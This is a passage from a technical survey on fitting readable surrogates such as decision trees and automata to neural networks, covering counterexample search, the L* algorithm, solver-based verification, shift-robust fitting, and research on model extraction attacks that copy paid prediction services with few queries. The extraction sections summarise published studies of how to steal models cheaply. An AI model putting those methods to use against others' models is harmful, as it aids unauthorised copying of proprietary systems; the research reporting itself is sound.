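Weighting can't help if the fitter never queries the inputs where the surrogate is wrong. Suppose the single-feature network has its threshold at 0.6 but also approves inputs between 0.20 and 0.25. Bisection queries 0.5, 0.75, 0.625 and 0.5625, and every later query falls between 0.5625 and 0.625. After about ten queries, it has found the threshold at 0.6 to within 0.001. The surrogate still disagrees with the network on 5% of inputs, and more bisection queries wouldn't change that.

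A committee doesn't help either. All its members are fitted to the same answers, none of which came from the pocket between 0.20 and 0.25, so they all refuse inputs there and there is no disagreement to prompt a query. A committee detects only the errors on which its members differ. Members of different kinds, or with different features available, would differ more often but could still make the same mistake.

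From the fitter's side, this failure looks like success. Disputed candidates become rare, new answers stop changing the surrogate, and any stopping rule based on the surrogate's own confidence ends the process. Only queries chosen without regard to that confidence can reveal the problem. (The next section covers methods that search for disagreements directly.)

Random queries find the pocket quickly in this example. Each has a 5% chance of landing in it, so 59 of them have a 95% chance of hitting it at least once. If every second query is random, that takes about 118 queries in total, and the bisection finishes after about twenty queries instead of ten. A minimum query probability has the same effect. With $p_{\min} = 0.1$, the fitter has to go through about 600 candidates, but it queries only about 60 of them at random. In both cases, the fitter would also have to allow the surrogate more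 cuts, because a single threshold can't represent the pocket.

The random queries also provide a running estimate of fidelity, provided the fitter compares the network's answer to each query with the surrogate's before refitting on it. If a fixed surrogate agrees with the network on all of 300 fresh random queries, we can say with 95% confidence that the two disagree on less than 1% of inputs drawn from the same distribution.

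This protection weakens as the number of features grows, because a pocket can then be as rare as the one-in-1,024 exception that TREPAN usually misses with 52 answers. Finding an exception that rare with 95% probability takes about 3,070 random queries.

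## Searching for disagreements and refitting

Random queries rarely hit an exception that covers one input in a million, and nothing directs uncertainty sampling toward it. The fitter can instead search directly for a counterexample, an input on which the surrogate and the network differ. The fitter adds the counterexample to the data with the network's output, refits the surrogate and searches again, until a search finds nothing or time runs out.

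### Equivalence and subset queries

Learning theory treats each search as a single equivalence query, which asks whether a hypothesis matches the target everywhere and returns a counterexample if it doesn't. In Angluin's worst case, a learner with only membership queries may have to try almost every combination to find a single exception. A learner with equivalence queries can propose "never true", get the exception back as the counterexample, and use one more query to confirm the corrected hypothesis. This count leaves out the work of finding the exception, which whoever answers the query still has to do.

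For a decision tree, an equivalence query amounts to one subset query per leaf, which checks whether the network gives every input in that leaf the leaf's class. Craven preferred membership queries partly because of the difficulty with hidden units and partly because methods that test whole regions usually restrict the kind of network. Thrun's VIA, the most general such method he reviewed, required only continuous, monotonic transfer functions, but it lacked an efficient way to search for rules and often produced overly specific ones. Because TREPAN relies on membership queries, it can never establish that a leaf's class is right for every input in the leaf.

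### The L* algorithm

Weiss, Goldberg and Yahav (2017) brought equivalence queries back for recurrent networks in *Extracting Automata from Recurrent Neural Networks Using Queries and Counterexamples*. A recurrent network reads a sequence one symbol at a time and updates its state, a vector of numbers, after each one. The networks in this paper accept or reject the sequence at the end. The surrogate is a deterministic finite automaton, which has a finite set of states, each with an "accept" or "reject" label and one outgoing transition per symbol.

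L*, which Angluin published in 1987, builds such an automaton from a table of membership queries. Each row is a sequence, each column is an ending, and each entry is the network's output for that sequence followed by that ending. If two sequences have different rows, they must lead to different states, because at least one ending produces different outputs after them.

Suppose a network reads a machine's daily log, where *a* is a normal day and *b* is a fault, and accepts logs without two faults in a row.

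1. L* starts with only the empty ending. The network accepts the empty log, *a* and *b*, so all the rows are the same, and L* proposes a one-state automaton that accepts everything.
2. The equivalence query returns the counterexample *bb*. L* takes the ending *b* from it and adds a column.
3. The row for *b* now differs from the row for the empty log, so *b* gets its own state. Extending *b* by one symbol gives *bb*, whose row is different again, so L* adds a third state.
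4. Extending *bb* produces no new rows, so L* proposes the automaton with three states, and a second equivalence query confirms it.

| Log so far | Followed by nothing | Followed by *b* |
|---|---|---|
| empty | accept | accept |
| *a* | accept | accept |
| *b* | accept | reject |
| *ba* | accept | accept |
| *bb* | reject | reject |
| *bba* | reject | reject |
| *bbb* | reject | reject |

This took 11 different membership queries and two equivalence queries. Each counterexample adds at least one state, so L* needs at most $n$ equivalence queries for an automaton with $n$ states.

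### Finding counterexamples inside a recurrent network

Nobody can answer an equivalence query for a real recurrent network exactly, so Weiss and colleagues approximate it with a second automaton. They divide the space of the network's state vectors into regions and treat each region as one state, taking its transitions and label from a single sample vector. They then trace this automaton and the one from L* side by side, starting with the shortest sequences. When the two automata conflict, the researchers run the network on the sequences involved. If the L* automaton is wrong about a sequence, that sequence is a counterexample. If the regions are too coarse, they split one with a support vector machine and restart the comparison.

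The method begins with a single region and usually adds one per split. An older method by Omlin and Giles divides every dimension of the state vector in advance. With only two intervals per dimension, a 50-dimensional state has $2^{50}$ cells. On Weiss and colleagues' networks, the older method failed to produce a complete automaton in 1,000 seconds. Starting with a single region can end the comparison too early, on a tiny automaton, so Weiss and colleagues make the first split much finer and supply one accepted and one rejected sequence at the start.

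They compared this search with random sampling on networks trained to recognise balanced parentheses among the letters a to z. Random sampling tried up to 1,000 strings of each length, and each method had 400 seconds. GRU and LSTM are two common types of recurrent network.

| Network | Search | Fidelity on training strings | Deepest nesting reproduced |
|---|---|---|---|
| GRU | network states | 99.98% | 8 |
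| GRU | random | 87.12% | 2 |
| LSTM | network states | 99.98% | 8 |
| LSTM | random | 94.19% | 3 |

With each counterexample, the automaton learned to handle one more level of nesting. For the GRU, the search through network states found ten counterexamples. Random sampling found two, and the second took 32.6 seconds. With 28 symbols, a random six-character string is "((()))" about once in 482 million draws. The fidelity figures depend on the training strings, more than half of which had balanced parentheses. On random strings, which are almost never balanced beyond the shallowest levels, the automata from random sampling would probably have scored close to 100% as well.

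The search also found an unbalanced string that the GRU accepted, although the network had classified all of its roughly 44,600 training strings correctly. But the search reads the network's internal states, so it needs more access than queries provide.

The two automata can agree without either one matching the network. In one LSTM experiment, the process stopped at a two-state automaton that matched the network poorly.

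### Transformers and black-box tests

Transformers have no state vector that they update symbol by symbol. Zhang, Wei and Sun (2024), in *Automata Extraction from Transformers*, therefore train a recurrent network to imitate the transformer and then extract an automaton from the recurrent network, so errors can enter at both steps. Adriaensen and Maene (2024), in *Extracting Moore Machines from Transformers using Queries and Counterexamples*, extract a Moore machine, which is an automaton whose states can have more than two labels. They avoid the intermediate network by using the activations just before the transformer's output layer as its state.

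They trained small one-layer transformers on seven simple languages, three times each, and recovered the intended machine in 19 of the 21 runs. For one language, the machine tracks whether the number of ones so far is odd or even. They recovered that machine in two of three runs. But at the end of 100-symbol sequences, the extracted machines agreed with the transformers only 49.6% of the time on average, no better than chance for two states. The transformers had trained on 32-symbol sequences and made errors on longer ones. The search had checked short sequences, found no conflict and stopped.

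A surrogate can also correctly reproduce a network's mistake. When Adriaensen and Maene trained transformers only on sequences of ones, the transformers never learned to reject anything. The extracted machines matched them perfectly on the test set and made this failure obvious.

Muškardin, Tappler and Aichernig (2023), in *Testing-based Black-box Extraction of Simple Models from RNNs and Transformers*, search for counterexamples by testing sequences, without looking inside the network. One of their automata had 18 states and an error rate of 0.0002% on validation sequences, but a stronger search still found many counterexamples.

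Agarwal, Faizi and colleagues (2026) note in *From Transformers to Weighted Automata* that a verifier that only queries the model and is never wrong needs, in the worst case, a number of queries proportional to the number of possible inputs. There are about 2.1 billion yes-or-no sequences of up to 30 symbols. Proving agreement on a large domain therefore generally requires either the network's weights or some known structure.

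### Searching the leaves of a tree

For a tree with single-feature cuts, the search can check one leaf at a time. Random search draws inputs from the leaf and queries the network on each. It works with any network and any type of feature, but its chance of finding a disagreement depends on how much of the leaf the tree and the network disagree on.

Gradient search starts from a point in the leaf and repeatedly changes the features in the direction that moves the network's score fastest towards the other class, without leaving the leaf. In the one-cut loan tree, the "approve" leaf contains all incomes above 0.51. At an income of 0.8 and savings of 0.7, the score depends only on savings, so the search lowers savings until the network refuses. At an income of 0.6 and savings of 0.9, the score depends only on income, so the search lowers income to the edge of the leaf at 0.51 and gets stuck there,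 with the network still approving. About a quarter of random starting points in this leaf fail in the same way, so a few restarts would be enough, but the fitter can't know how many a large network would need. Gradient search also doesn't apply directly to categorical features, which can't be changed in small steps.

Exact search turns the question into constraints for a solver. If the input $z$ of a ReLU unit lies between a negative bound $L$ and a positive bound $U$, a mixed-integer solver can represent the unit's output $y$ with a variable $a$ that is either 0 or 1:

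$$y \ge 0, \qquad y \ge z, \qquad y \le U a, \qquad y \le z - L(1 - a).$$

These constraints force $y$ to be zero when $a = 0$ and to equal $z$ when $a = 1$. The solver minimises the score of the leaf's class subject to these constraints and the leaf's limits. If the minimum is positive, the network gives that class to every input in the leaf. If it is negative, the solver returns an input with a negative score.

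With 300 units that could be on or off, there are up to $2^{300}$, or about $2 \times 10^{90}$, combinations. Solvers avoid checking most of them by bounding the score. For example, in a loan-tree leaf where both features exceed 0.51, the income term is at least 0.51 and the subtracted term is at most 0.49, so the score is at least $0.51 - 0.49 - 0.5 = -0.48$. This bound does not prove the leaf correct, because it uses the lowest income in one term and the highest in the other. If the solver handles income above savings and income below savings as separate cases, the minimum score is 0.01 in both, which proves the leaf correct.

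### How large a network exact search can handle

Neural network verification is NP-hard in general, but *Do Feature Interactions Break Explainability?* (2026) reports that verifiers have become much more scalable in recent years, particularly the CROWN family, which propagates bounds through the network unit by unit. Their scalability depends heavily on the network type and the size of the input region.

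Binarized networks, whose weights and activations take only two values, are the most convenient because they translate into pure logic. *Verifying Properties of Binarized Deep Neural Networks* (2017) encodes them for a satisfiability (SAT) solver, which can then prove two networks equivalent or return an input on which they differ. According to *Verification of Binarized Neural Networks via Inter-Neuron Factoring* (2017), a similar approach scales to networks with thousands of inputs and nodes. For ordinary ReLU networks, the early solver Reluplex finished most of its checks on aircraft collision-avoidance networks with five inputs and 300 hidden units each. *On Neural Network Equivalence Checking using SMT Solvers* (2022) compares two networks with solvers that handle arithmetic as well as logic, and reports significant limits on network size.

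A SAT solver can answer L*-style equivalence queries exactly. *An Automata-Theoretic Approach to Synthesizing Binarized Neural Networks* (2023) describes a learner that converts a binarized network on a given region of inputs into a decision diagram, which is a graph of yes-or-no questions. The solver checks each diagram the learner proposes. The final diagram is equivalent to the network on that region, though it may be far too large to read.

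For language models, exact checks cover only small pieces. *Towards Verifiable Transformers* (2026) fits a small ReLU network to one circuit of a transformer, writes a short program for the same task, and uses a solver to compare the program with the small network. Some programs that matched every example in the data set failed this check. In one case, the circuit and the small network output a single quotation mark where the program output a double one. A successful check applies only to the small network, or to a finite table of the circuit's outputs, and the paper states that it doesn't verify the whole language model.

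### What an empty search means

If an exact search finishes without finding a counterexample, the surrogate and network agree everywhere in the searched domain, whatever the distribution of inputs within it. This is a much stronger conclusion than any number of random queries can support. When a random or gradient search finds no counterexample, the surrogate may still be wrong, as with the transformers above.

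If the domain includes impossible inputs, the solver may return those first, because the most extreme violations tend to lie at the edges of the feature ranges. Rules that are too strict in excluding them leave some real inputs outside the proof. The encoding must also match the network that people run. *Towards Verifiable Transformers* measures the difference between its encoding and the running model's floating-point arithmetic, but doesn't prove a bound on that difference.

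Partial results are useful too. If the solver verifies seven of a tree's ten leaves and runs out of time on the others, a reader can rely on those seven and treat the rest with suspicion.

### Counterexamples that don't help

A genuine counterexample can still be of little use for refitting. In the one-cut tree's "approve" leaf, the network's score reaches its minimum of −0.5 at every point where savings are zero, so a solver may return any of them.

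Suppose the solver returns an income of 1. The refitted tree then has to add a cut on savings at 0.26, halfway between 0 and the lowest approved savings of 0.52. If the solver keeps returning points at the high-income end, the next four counterexamples move the cut to 0.39, 0.455, 0.488 and then 0.504. The solver now finds no disagreement anywhere in the square, provided it ignores inputs whose score is within 0.01 of zero. Without such a tolerance, the search would keep returning points from ever thinner slivers around 0.50.

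Suppose the solver returns an income just above 0.51. The lowest approved income in the data is 0.53, so the refitted tree can move its income cut to 0.52. The next counterexample moves it to 0.525, and so on. Each round corrects the tree on the latest counterexample but leaves nearly the whole corner wrong. Adding several widely spaced counterexamples per round avoids this.

Weiss and colleagues had a similar problem with long counterexamples, which often made the automaton much larger without improving it elsewhere, so they always used the shortest one available.

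### When refitting moves the errors

With a surrogate of fixed size, the loop may never settle. Suppose the loan tree is allowed only one cut, and each search returns an input well inside a corner where tree and network disagree. The tree starts with a cut on income, so the counterexamples come from the high-income, low-savings corner. Once there are seven, they outnumber the six applicants with a low income and high savings, and the tree switches to a cut on savings. The counterexamples then come from the low-income, high-savings corner, and two of them are enough to switch the tree back to income. From then on, the tree switches cuts every two rounds.

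Fidelity on real applicants also alternates, between the 99.1% and 90% from the earlier example. The remaining error is approximation error, which no counterexample can remove.

An automaton can grow instead, but it may become unreadable. Muškardin and colleagues got an error rate of 0.12% with 200 states on one of their recurrent networks, and 0.075% with 7,708 states. Weiss and colleagues trained an LSTM to recognise simple email addresses that scored 100% on 40,000 training strings and 2,000 test strings. The search quickly found that the network wrongly accepts "25.net". But after about three minutes, the automaton had 134 states and its accuracy on the training strings was close to random, which made it useless as a surrogate. Weiss and colleagues suspect that no small automaton could represent this network.

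In *Synthesis and Verification of Register Automata over Data Sequences*, Hong, Jiang and colleagues (2025) use automata with a few memory cells for numbers as surrogates. The cells let a surrogate compare today's price with an earlier peak, for example. After each fit, the researchers draw 600 fresh sequences and accept the surrogate only if it disagrees with the network on at most 30 and small changes to the other sequences don't flip the surrogate's output. Otherwise, they add the sequences that caused the failure to the data and refit. But if a small change flips the network's output as well, they stop and report the network as unstable.

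Of 190 runs on LSTMs and transformers, 142 ended that way and 38 produced an accepted surrogate, with a median agreement of 99.6%. The other ten were unresolved after ten rounds, and in seven of these the surrogate still disagreed with the network too often. Excluding the 142 runs that stopped because of the network itself, about one in five failed, on benchmarks that mostly had a simple underlying rule.

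To limit the damage, the fitter can weight each counterexample by its region's probability under the target distribution, instead of giving it the same weight as a real row. It can also score every refit on the same separate sample from that distribution and keep the best surrogate, which may not be the last. For trees, the fitter can also check exactly what each repair changed. Wei, Nair and colleagues (2022) show in *On the Safety of Interpretable Machine Learning* that the largest deviation between a model and a reference model can be computed exactly and efficiently when both are decision trees. Two ten-leaf trees overlap in at most 100 boxes, so finding every box where the old and new trees differ takes no queries and almost no computation.

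If refitting keeps moving the errors elsewhere, it may be better to limit the surrogate to part of the input space. Vidal and Ferry describe hybrid models, which use a readable component in one region and a complex model elsewhere. The one-cut loan tree could cover everyone except applicants with a high income and low savings, whom the original network would continue to handle. The tree would keep its 99.1% fidelity on real applicants, and a reader would know where it doesn't apply.

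## What model extraction shows about agreement across the input space

Someone who fits a surrogate to their own network can usually run millions of queries and has little reason to count them. Companies that sell predictions charge for each query, so anyone copying their models without permission wants to make as few as possible. Security researchers call this kind of copying model extraction, and they have measured agreement per query more often than interpretability researchers have. Chandrasekaran and colleagues' experiments with uncertainty sampling are part of this work. Most of the copies are uninterpretable networks, but like surrogates they can disagree with the original wherever queries were scarce.

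### Accuracy, fidelity and equivalence

Jagielski, Carlini and colleagues (2019), in *High Accuracy and High Fidelity Extraction of Neural Networks*, distinguish three aims of model extraction: accuracy on the true labels, fidelity under a stated distribution, and functional equivalence. A functionally equivalent model gives the same output as the original on every possible input, so it has 100% fidelity under every distribution.

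A copy can be accurate enough for a thief and still often disagree with the original model. Jagielski and colleagues queried an image classifier trained on a billion Instagram images. It is right on 84.2% of ImageNet, a benchmark with 1,000 classes. After about 130,000 queries, their best copy was right on 64.5%. They count this as a success because the same kind of network trained on the true labels reached only 62.5%. But the copy must have disagreed with the original on at least 19.7% of the test images, the difference between their accuracies.

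Equivalence can take too many queries to achieve, even for small networks. Jagielski and colleagues prove that some two-layer networks of width $3k$ take on the order of $p^k$ queries to copy exactly, where $p$ is the number of values each feature can take. Their proof uses a network whose output is non-zero only in a tiny part of the input space, much like Angluin's single exception. With 8-bit pixels, $p$ is 256, so a network 12 units wide can require about 4.3 billion queries.

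Gradient descent provably needs a number of samples that grows exponentially with network depth to copy random deep networks faithfully. The same holds for any learner that uses only noisy averages over the data. Greedy tree learners choose splits from class proportions, which are such averages, so they presumably have the same limitation. The result may not carry over to trained networks, which are much more regular than random ones.

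### Agreement on test data and on uniform inputs

In *Stealing Machine Learning Models via Prediction APIs*, Tramèr, Zhang and colleagues (2016) measured how often a copied model disagreed with the original on held-out rows of the original data and on 10,000 inputs drawn uniformly from the feature space. One of the models they copied was a network with 20 hidden units and 2,225 parameters, trained on the Adult census data, that returned a probability for each of five classes. They queried it on random inputs and trained a network of the same architecture to reproduce the probabilities.

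| Queries | Disagreement on test rows | Disagreement on uniform inputs |
|---|---|---|
| 1,112 | 1.83% | 5.68% |
| 2,225 | 1.32% | 2.77% |
| 4,450 | 0.11% | 0.18% |
| 11,125 | 0.04% | 0.01% |

With the fewest queries, disagreement between the copy and the original was three times as high on uniform inputs as on test rows. With ten times as many queries, it almost disappeared on both. This is expected when the copy can represent the original exactly, because any disagreement then comes from sampling error or a failure in training.

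Tramèr and colleagues also tried extracting models using only class labels. They drew inputs uniformly, searched along lines for points close to the boundary, or used uncertainty sampling. For linear classifiers with two classes, uncertainty sampling worked best, producing copies that matched the originals on over 99% of inputs after 827 queries on average. It also worked best for linear models with more classes, but there line search did no better than uniform queries, possibly because it had to divide its queries among several boundaries.

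For networks, neither line search nor uncertainty sampling did much better than uniform queries. With an average of 108,200 queries that returned only labels, the copies agreed with the originals on 99.16% of test rows and 98.24% of uniform inputs. (The paper prints these figures as errors, which must be a slip.) When queries returned probabilities, an average of 5,410 were enough for over 99.9% agreement. Using only labels therefore took 20 times as many queries and still left at least eight times as much disagreement on test rows.

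Copies fitted to uniform queries matched the originals better on real rows than on uniform inputs. Tramèr and colleagues found the same pattern for linear models with several classes, and suggest that real rows lie far from the boundaries because the originals separate the classes by wide margins. A small error in the position of a boundary then affects few real rows. So higher fidelity on test data doesn't necessarily mean that the fitter neglected the rest of the space, because real rows can be easier to match.

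A copy can agree with the original model less often on real inputs than on uniformly random ones. Tramèr and colleagues copied a spam filter that was a decision tree, using a method that identifies each leaf by its class and confidence score. The copy agreed with the original on 100% of uniform inputs but only 87.2% of real emails. The tree's 219 leaves had only 78 distinct combinations of class and score, so the method missed some splits between leaves that shared a combination. Those splits were probably in a small region of the input space where most real emails fall.

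Uniform samples easily miss such regions. If real rows occupy only the lowest tenth of each of five features, one uniform input in 100,000 falls in their region, and a sample of 10,000 has a 90% chance of containing none. So neither measure can replace the other, even as a pessimistic estimate.

### Different copies from the same answers

Jagielski and colleagues tested how much of a copy's behaviour is determined by the original network's answers. They used the original to label clothing images from Fashion-MNIST, then trained copies on those labelled images, varying the starting weights and the order of the images. The copies agreed with one another on 93.4% of test images but on only 60.2% of images made of uniform noise. They agreed on 67.1% of test images in which each pixel had been altered by up to a tenth of the brightness range, in a direction chosen to mislead the original.

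Fixing the starting weights and the order of the images raised these figures only to 93.7%, 65.7% and 73.6%. The remaining differences came from small variations in how graphics processors carry out the arithmetic.

This is essentially the check suggested earlier for generated inputs, comparing two networks trained on the same data. The copies learned from identical answers, so those answers did not determine the class of at least 40% of the noise images. Tramèr and colleagues got about 98% agreement on uniform inputs because they had queried such inputs and their networks were much smaller.

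A tree learner with no random steps would hide this problem because it would return the same tree every time, even though the classes that tree assigns to noise images would be just as arbitrary. Repeating the fit with different random choices, or on resampled queries, would reveal the variation.

*Model Stealing Through the Lens of Model Multiplicity* (2026) also examines the range of possible copies of a network. It copies one network per data set, then creates 5,000 variants of the copy at each of ten settings by randomly switching off units. It uses 60% of each data set to train the original, 20% for the queries and 20% for testing. The queries and test rows therefore come from the same distribution, so high agreement on the test rows would be little evidence of agreement anywhere else.

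### Borrowing images from elsewhere

Uniform queries worked for networks with about 100 features or fewer, but they fail on images. Pal, Gupta and colleagues (2019), in *A framework for the extraction of Deep Neural Networks*, tried to copy a classifier of small colour photographs from CIFAR-10, each with 3,072 features. After 100,000 noise queries, the copy agreed with the original on 10.6% of test images, about the same as guessing among ten classes. The original classified a large share of the noise images as frogs, so the copy saw few examples of the other classes.

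One remedy is to query the network with natural images collected for some other purpose. Orekondy, Schiele and Fritz (2019), in *Knockoff Nets*, copied image classifiers this way without knowing what data the originals had been trained on. According to *Extraction of Complex DNN Models* (2019), the method samples images from ImageNet and trains the copy on the full list of probabilities the original returns for each. The copies in *Knockoff Nets* performed well even when their architecture differed from the original's, and a reasonable copy of a commercial image-analysis service cost as little as $30. The survey *Privacy Inference Attacks and Defenses in Cloud-based Deep Neural Network* (2021) reports a later test in which changing the architecture did little harm if both networks had been pre-trained.

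*Efficient Defense Against Model Stealing Attacks on Convolutional Neural Networks* (2023) points out that Knockoff Nets takes thousands of queries, while MAZE and DFME, later methods that generate their own images, take millions. Jagielski and colleagues classify Knockoff Nets as extraction for task accuracy, so its success is only indirect evidence about fidelity.

Pal and colleagues measured fidelity directly. Their method, a later version of which they published as *ActiveThief* (2020), also takes images from ImageNet, but chooses them in rounds based on what the copy has learned so far. The table shows how often the copy and the original agree on test images from the original's own data. The columns for 10,000 and 30,000 queries give the best result from five selection methods. The original returned only class labels unless otherwise noted in the heading.

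| Task | 10,000 queries | 10,000 queries, probabilities | 30,000 queries | 100,000 queries | 100,000 noise queries |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Handwritten digits | 95.8% | 98.6% | 98.2% | 98.8% | about 20% |
| Clothing | 73.5% | 82.1% | 83.4% | 84.2% | 17.6% |
| Small photographs | 64.2% | 77.3% | 78.4% | 81.6% | 10.6% |
| Traffic signs | 72.7% | 86.9% | 86.7% | 91.4% | 45.5% |

A copy can learn to recognise digits from photographs of animals and household objects. The edges and shapes in these photographs spread the original model's predictions over all its classes, while noise does not. On every task, 10,000 queries that returned probabilities worked about as well as 30,000 that returned only labels.

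Choosing the images carefully helped less consistently. At 30,000 queries, the best selection method beat random selection by 11.8 points on the clothing task but by only 0.8 to 2.9 points on the other tasks. Uncertainty sampling did worse than random selection in 6 of 20 comparisons. The method that won most often, with 13 wins, first picked images close to the copy's boundary and then kept a varied subset. This fits the earlier observation that several widely spaced counterexamples help more than a single one.

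An older approach repeatedly perturbs a few real images to trace the model's decision boundary near them. *D-ADD* (2025) notes that copies made this way are much less accurate than those made by other methods. The queries stay close to a few starting points, so the copy probably learns little about the rest of the data.

Unlabelled images can also reduce the number of queries needed. Jagielski and colleagues copied a CIFAR-10 classifier with 250 queries and a training method that also learns from unlabelled images. On test images, the copy's fidelity was 88.8%, compared with 87.4% for ordinary training on 4,000 queries. The unlabelled images came from the original's training set, so they show what realistic photographs look like and wouldn't be expected to help on other kinds of input.

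### Exact copies of forests

*From Counterfactuals to Trees* (Khouna, Ferry and Vidal, 2025) shows how to copy decision trees and random forests exactly when each query returns much more information than a label alone. Each answer gives the input's class and its nearest counterfactual, which is the closest input with a different class. Some prediction services may offer such answers as explanations, for example to tell a rejected applicant what would have to change.

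The method starts with the whole input space as one box:

1. It queries the centre of the box and asks for the nearest counterfactual inside the box.
2. If there is one, the method cuts the box at the counterfactual's value of every feature that changed, and repeats the process in each of the resulting boxes.
3. If there is none, every input in the box has the same class, and the box becomes a leaf.

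The method also works on the loan network, which is not a forest, because its boundary consists of two axis-parallel cuts. The network rejects the applicant at the centre of the square, and the nearest approved applicant is just above 0.5 on both income and savings. This one counterfactual reveals both cuts. No counterfactual exists inside any of the resulting boxes, so the copy is exact.

Knowing that a box contains no counterfactual gives the class of infinitely many points, whereas a label gives the class of only one. It is equivalent to a "yes" to a subset query, and Khouna and colleagues get it from a mixed-integer solver that has access to the forest itself.

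The method was tested on forests of 5 to 100 trees, trained on the COMPAS data about criminal defendants. It recovered every forest exactly, using between 74 and 148 queries on average. Two other methods, which train a new forest on the counterfactuals, used 3,000 queries each. Their fidelity was 0.99 or 1.00 on 3,000 uniformly sampled inputs and between 0.98 and 1.00 on test rows.

The gap between the two measures was at most about 0.02 here, but this was an easy test of coverage. The data have only five features, three of them yes-or-no, so 3,000 queries could probably reach most of the distinct regions.

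More features make even this method expensive in the worst case. If the forest uses $s_i$ thresholds on feature $i$, Khouna and colleagues' formula for the largest number of queries simplifies to

$$2\prod_i (s_i + 1) - 1.$$

Twenty thresholds require up to 241 queries if they are divided equally between two features and up to 118,097 if they are divided equally among ten. Khouna and colleagues prove that no method that splits the space this way needs fewer queries in the worst case.

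The nearest counterfactuals were useful only to a method that exploited their being nearest. The two other methods, which treat counterfactuals as ordinary training examples, usually did better with a heuristic that returned more distant and varied ones. Nearest counterfactuals all lie on the boundary, so training on them covers less of the space. Fitting a tree to a network's counterfactuals would probably have the same problem.

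### Why a small tree can't copy a network this way

For a small ReLU network, the solvers described in the previous section could also find nearest counterfactuals. The main difficulty is the shape of the boundary. Suppose a network approves applicants whose income and savings total more than 1.2. From the centre of the square, the nearest approved point is at about 0.6 on both features. Cutting both features there gives four boxes, two with a single class and two that the slanted boundary runs through.

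After another round, the boundary still crosses four of the ten boxes, and those four cover 23% of the square. More rounds shrink the crossed boxes but never eliminate them. The copy gets closer to the network only by adding leaves, so a copy limited to ten leaves is still far from exact.

Approximation error is also the main reason to be careful with the other results. Tramèr and colleagues gave each copy the same form as its original, so a perfect copy was possible. They call this proper extraction, and describe fitting readable models to networks, as Craven and Shavlik did with trees, as improper extraction. With enough queries, Tramèr and colleagues' copy of the Adult network became nearly exact, whereas extra inputs hardly improved the fidelity of Zhou and colleagues' approximation trees.

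A mismatch in architecture can reduce agreement even between two networks. Pal and colleagues' copy of their largest clothing classifier reached 84.0% agreement when it had the same architecture, but 73.4% when it had one fewer block of layers. On some other tasks, a smaller copy did just as well or better. A ten-leaf tree that tests one pixel at a time differs far more from an image classifier than two convolutional networks do from each other. The query counts in this section are therefore a poor guide to the agreement a readable surrogate can reach.

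A surrogate can still benefit from probabilities, though probably less than a network does. Suppose two applicants to the loan network both have an income of 0.95, but one has savings of 0.8 and the other 0.7. The labels show only that the network approves both. The scores, 0.3 and 0.2, fall by 0.1 for each 0.1 drop in savings, so a copier who knows that the score is linear there can calculate that it reaches zero at savings of 0.5. Bisection with labels takes about nine queries to find this cut to within 0.001.

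An ordinary tree learner doesn't extrapolate like this. It can fit a tree to the scores by choosing cuts that separate high average scores from low ones, but those cuts may not fall on the boundary between classes. Scores are still useful for choosing queries near the boundary, which is how ALPA uses them. Tramèr and colleagues expected greedy learners to do badly at copying trees from labels alone, so they didn't test it.

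Extraction can also be a first step when the original network is available only through a paid service. Pal and colleagues suggest training a readable model, such as a decision tree, to explain a proprietary network. One could first copy the network with another network, then fit the tree to the copy using as many free queries as needed. On any given input distribution, the tree's disagreement with the original is at most its disagreement with the copy plus the copy's disagreement with the original. With Tramèr and colleagues' copy, made from 4,450 queries, the extra step would add at most 0.18 percentage points of disagreement on uniform inputs. With Pal and colleagues' copy of the photograph classifier, made from 100,000 queries, it could add up to 18 points on test images, and nobody measured the effect on other images.

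## Fitting to shifted and perturbed inputs

A network trained at one hospital may later run at another, where the patients are older and the laboratory uses different equipment. Someone who expects such a change can alter inputs to reflect it, query the network on them, and include the results when fitting the surrogate. Active sampling and counterexample search instead choose inputs that expose the surrogate's errors.

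### Which shifts each kind of extra input covers

The simplest method is to add random noise to real rows, as approximation trees do. This covers measurement errors, rounding and small changes in averages. In the loan example, it would probably reveal the missing cut, as ALPA would. Noise misses larger changes and is slow to find the particular change that matters. If the network's output flips only when one feature rises by at least three standard deviations of the noise, about one noisy copy in 740 goes that far.

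Interpolation, or mixup, takes weighted averages of pairs of rows. It can fill large gaps between groups. Averages of applicants from the three occupied quarters of the loan square can reach half of the empty corner, the half nearest the centre. But interpolation never goes beyond the extremes of the data, and it makes unusual values rarer. With a weight drawn uniformly between 0 and 1, averaging two independent rows cuts each feature's variance by a third. It also makes little sense for categorical features, since nobody is 40% married. (MUNGE avoids this by swapping values.)

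Reweighting or resampling subgroups prepares the surrogate for a change in their proportions, but it adds no new inputs. Reweighting the 60 loan applicants would still leave none of them in the empty corner.

Resampling doesn't always help even the groups it targets. Balagopalan, Zhang and colleagues (2022), in *The Road to Explainability is Paved with Bias*, fitted small trees to networks and logistic regressions on four data sets. For a network that predicts whether law students pass the bar exam, the tree's fidelity was 11.5 points lower for the worst-matched racial group than on average. They then duplicated rows from the smaller groups until all groups were the same size. This didn't help on most data sets, and it made the gap much larger for a logistic regression that predicts deaths in intensive care.

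One possible reason is that the smallest group doesn't always have the lowest fidelity, so duplication can favour the wrong group. Duplicates also add no information about the network, whereas new queries in the poorly matched group would. Balagopalan and colleagues had more success with LIME's linear surrogates when they gave extra weight to inputs that a first surrogate got wrong. This narrowed the gaps on three of the four data sets when the original model was a network.

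Rows from another site or period capture a real shift, including features that changed together. But a third site can differ in other ways, and later data can contain changes that these rows don't.

The fitter can also query the network on unrelated data, as Knockoff Nets does with photographs. This spreads the queries widely but doesn't target any particular shift. It works best for images because they share a format whatever they show, while an unrelated table would usually have different columns from the training data.

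### Minimising the worst disagreement over a set of shifts

All of these procedures add particular inputs on the assumption that they resemble future ones. *Robust and Stable Black Box Explanations* (Lakkaraju, Arsov and Bastani, 2020) introduces ROPE, a method that instead defines a set of possible shifts and fits the surrogate to the worst of them.

The motivating example has two features that are always equal. The network tests whether the second is positive and the surrogate tests whether the first is, so they agree on every input even though the surrogate uses the wrong feature. If the features become independent and each is positive half the time, agreement falls to 50%.

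Let $p$ be the original distribution, $\delta$ a shift that adds a fixed amount to each feature, and $\Delta$ the set of shifts to prepare for. Let $\ell$ be a loss that measures how far the surrogate's output is from the network's. The ideal surrogate is

$$\hat g = \arg\min_{g}\; \max_{\delta \in \Delta}\; \mathbb{E}_{x \sim p}\left[\ell\big(g(x+\delta),\, f(x+\delta)\big)\right].$$

Finding the worst shift for the whole population can be intractable, so Lakkaraju and colleagues minimise an upper bound:

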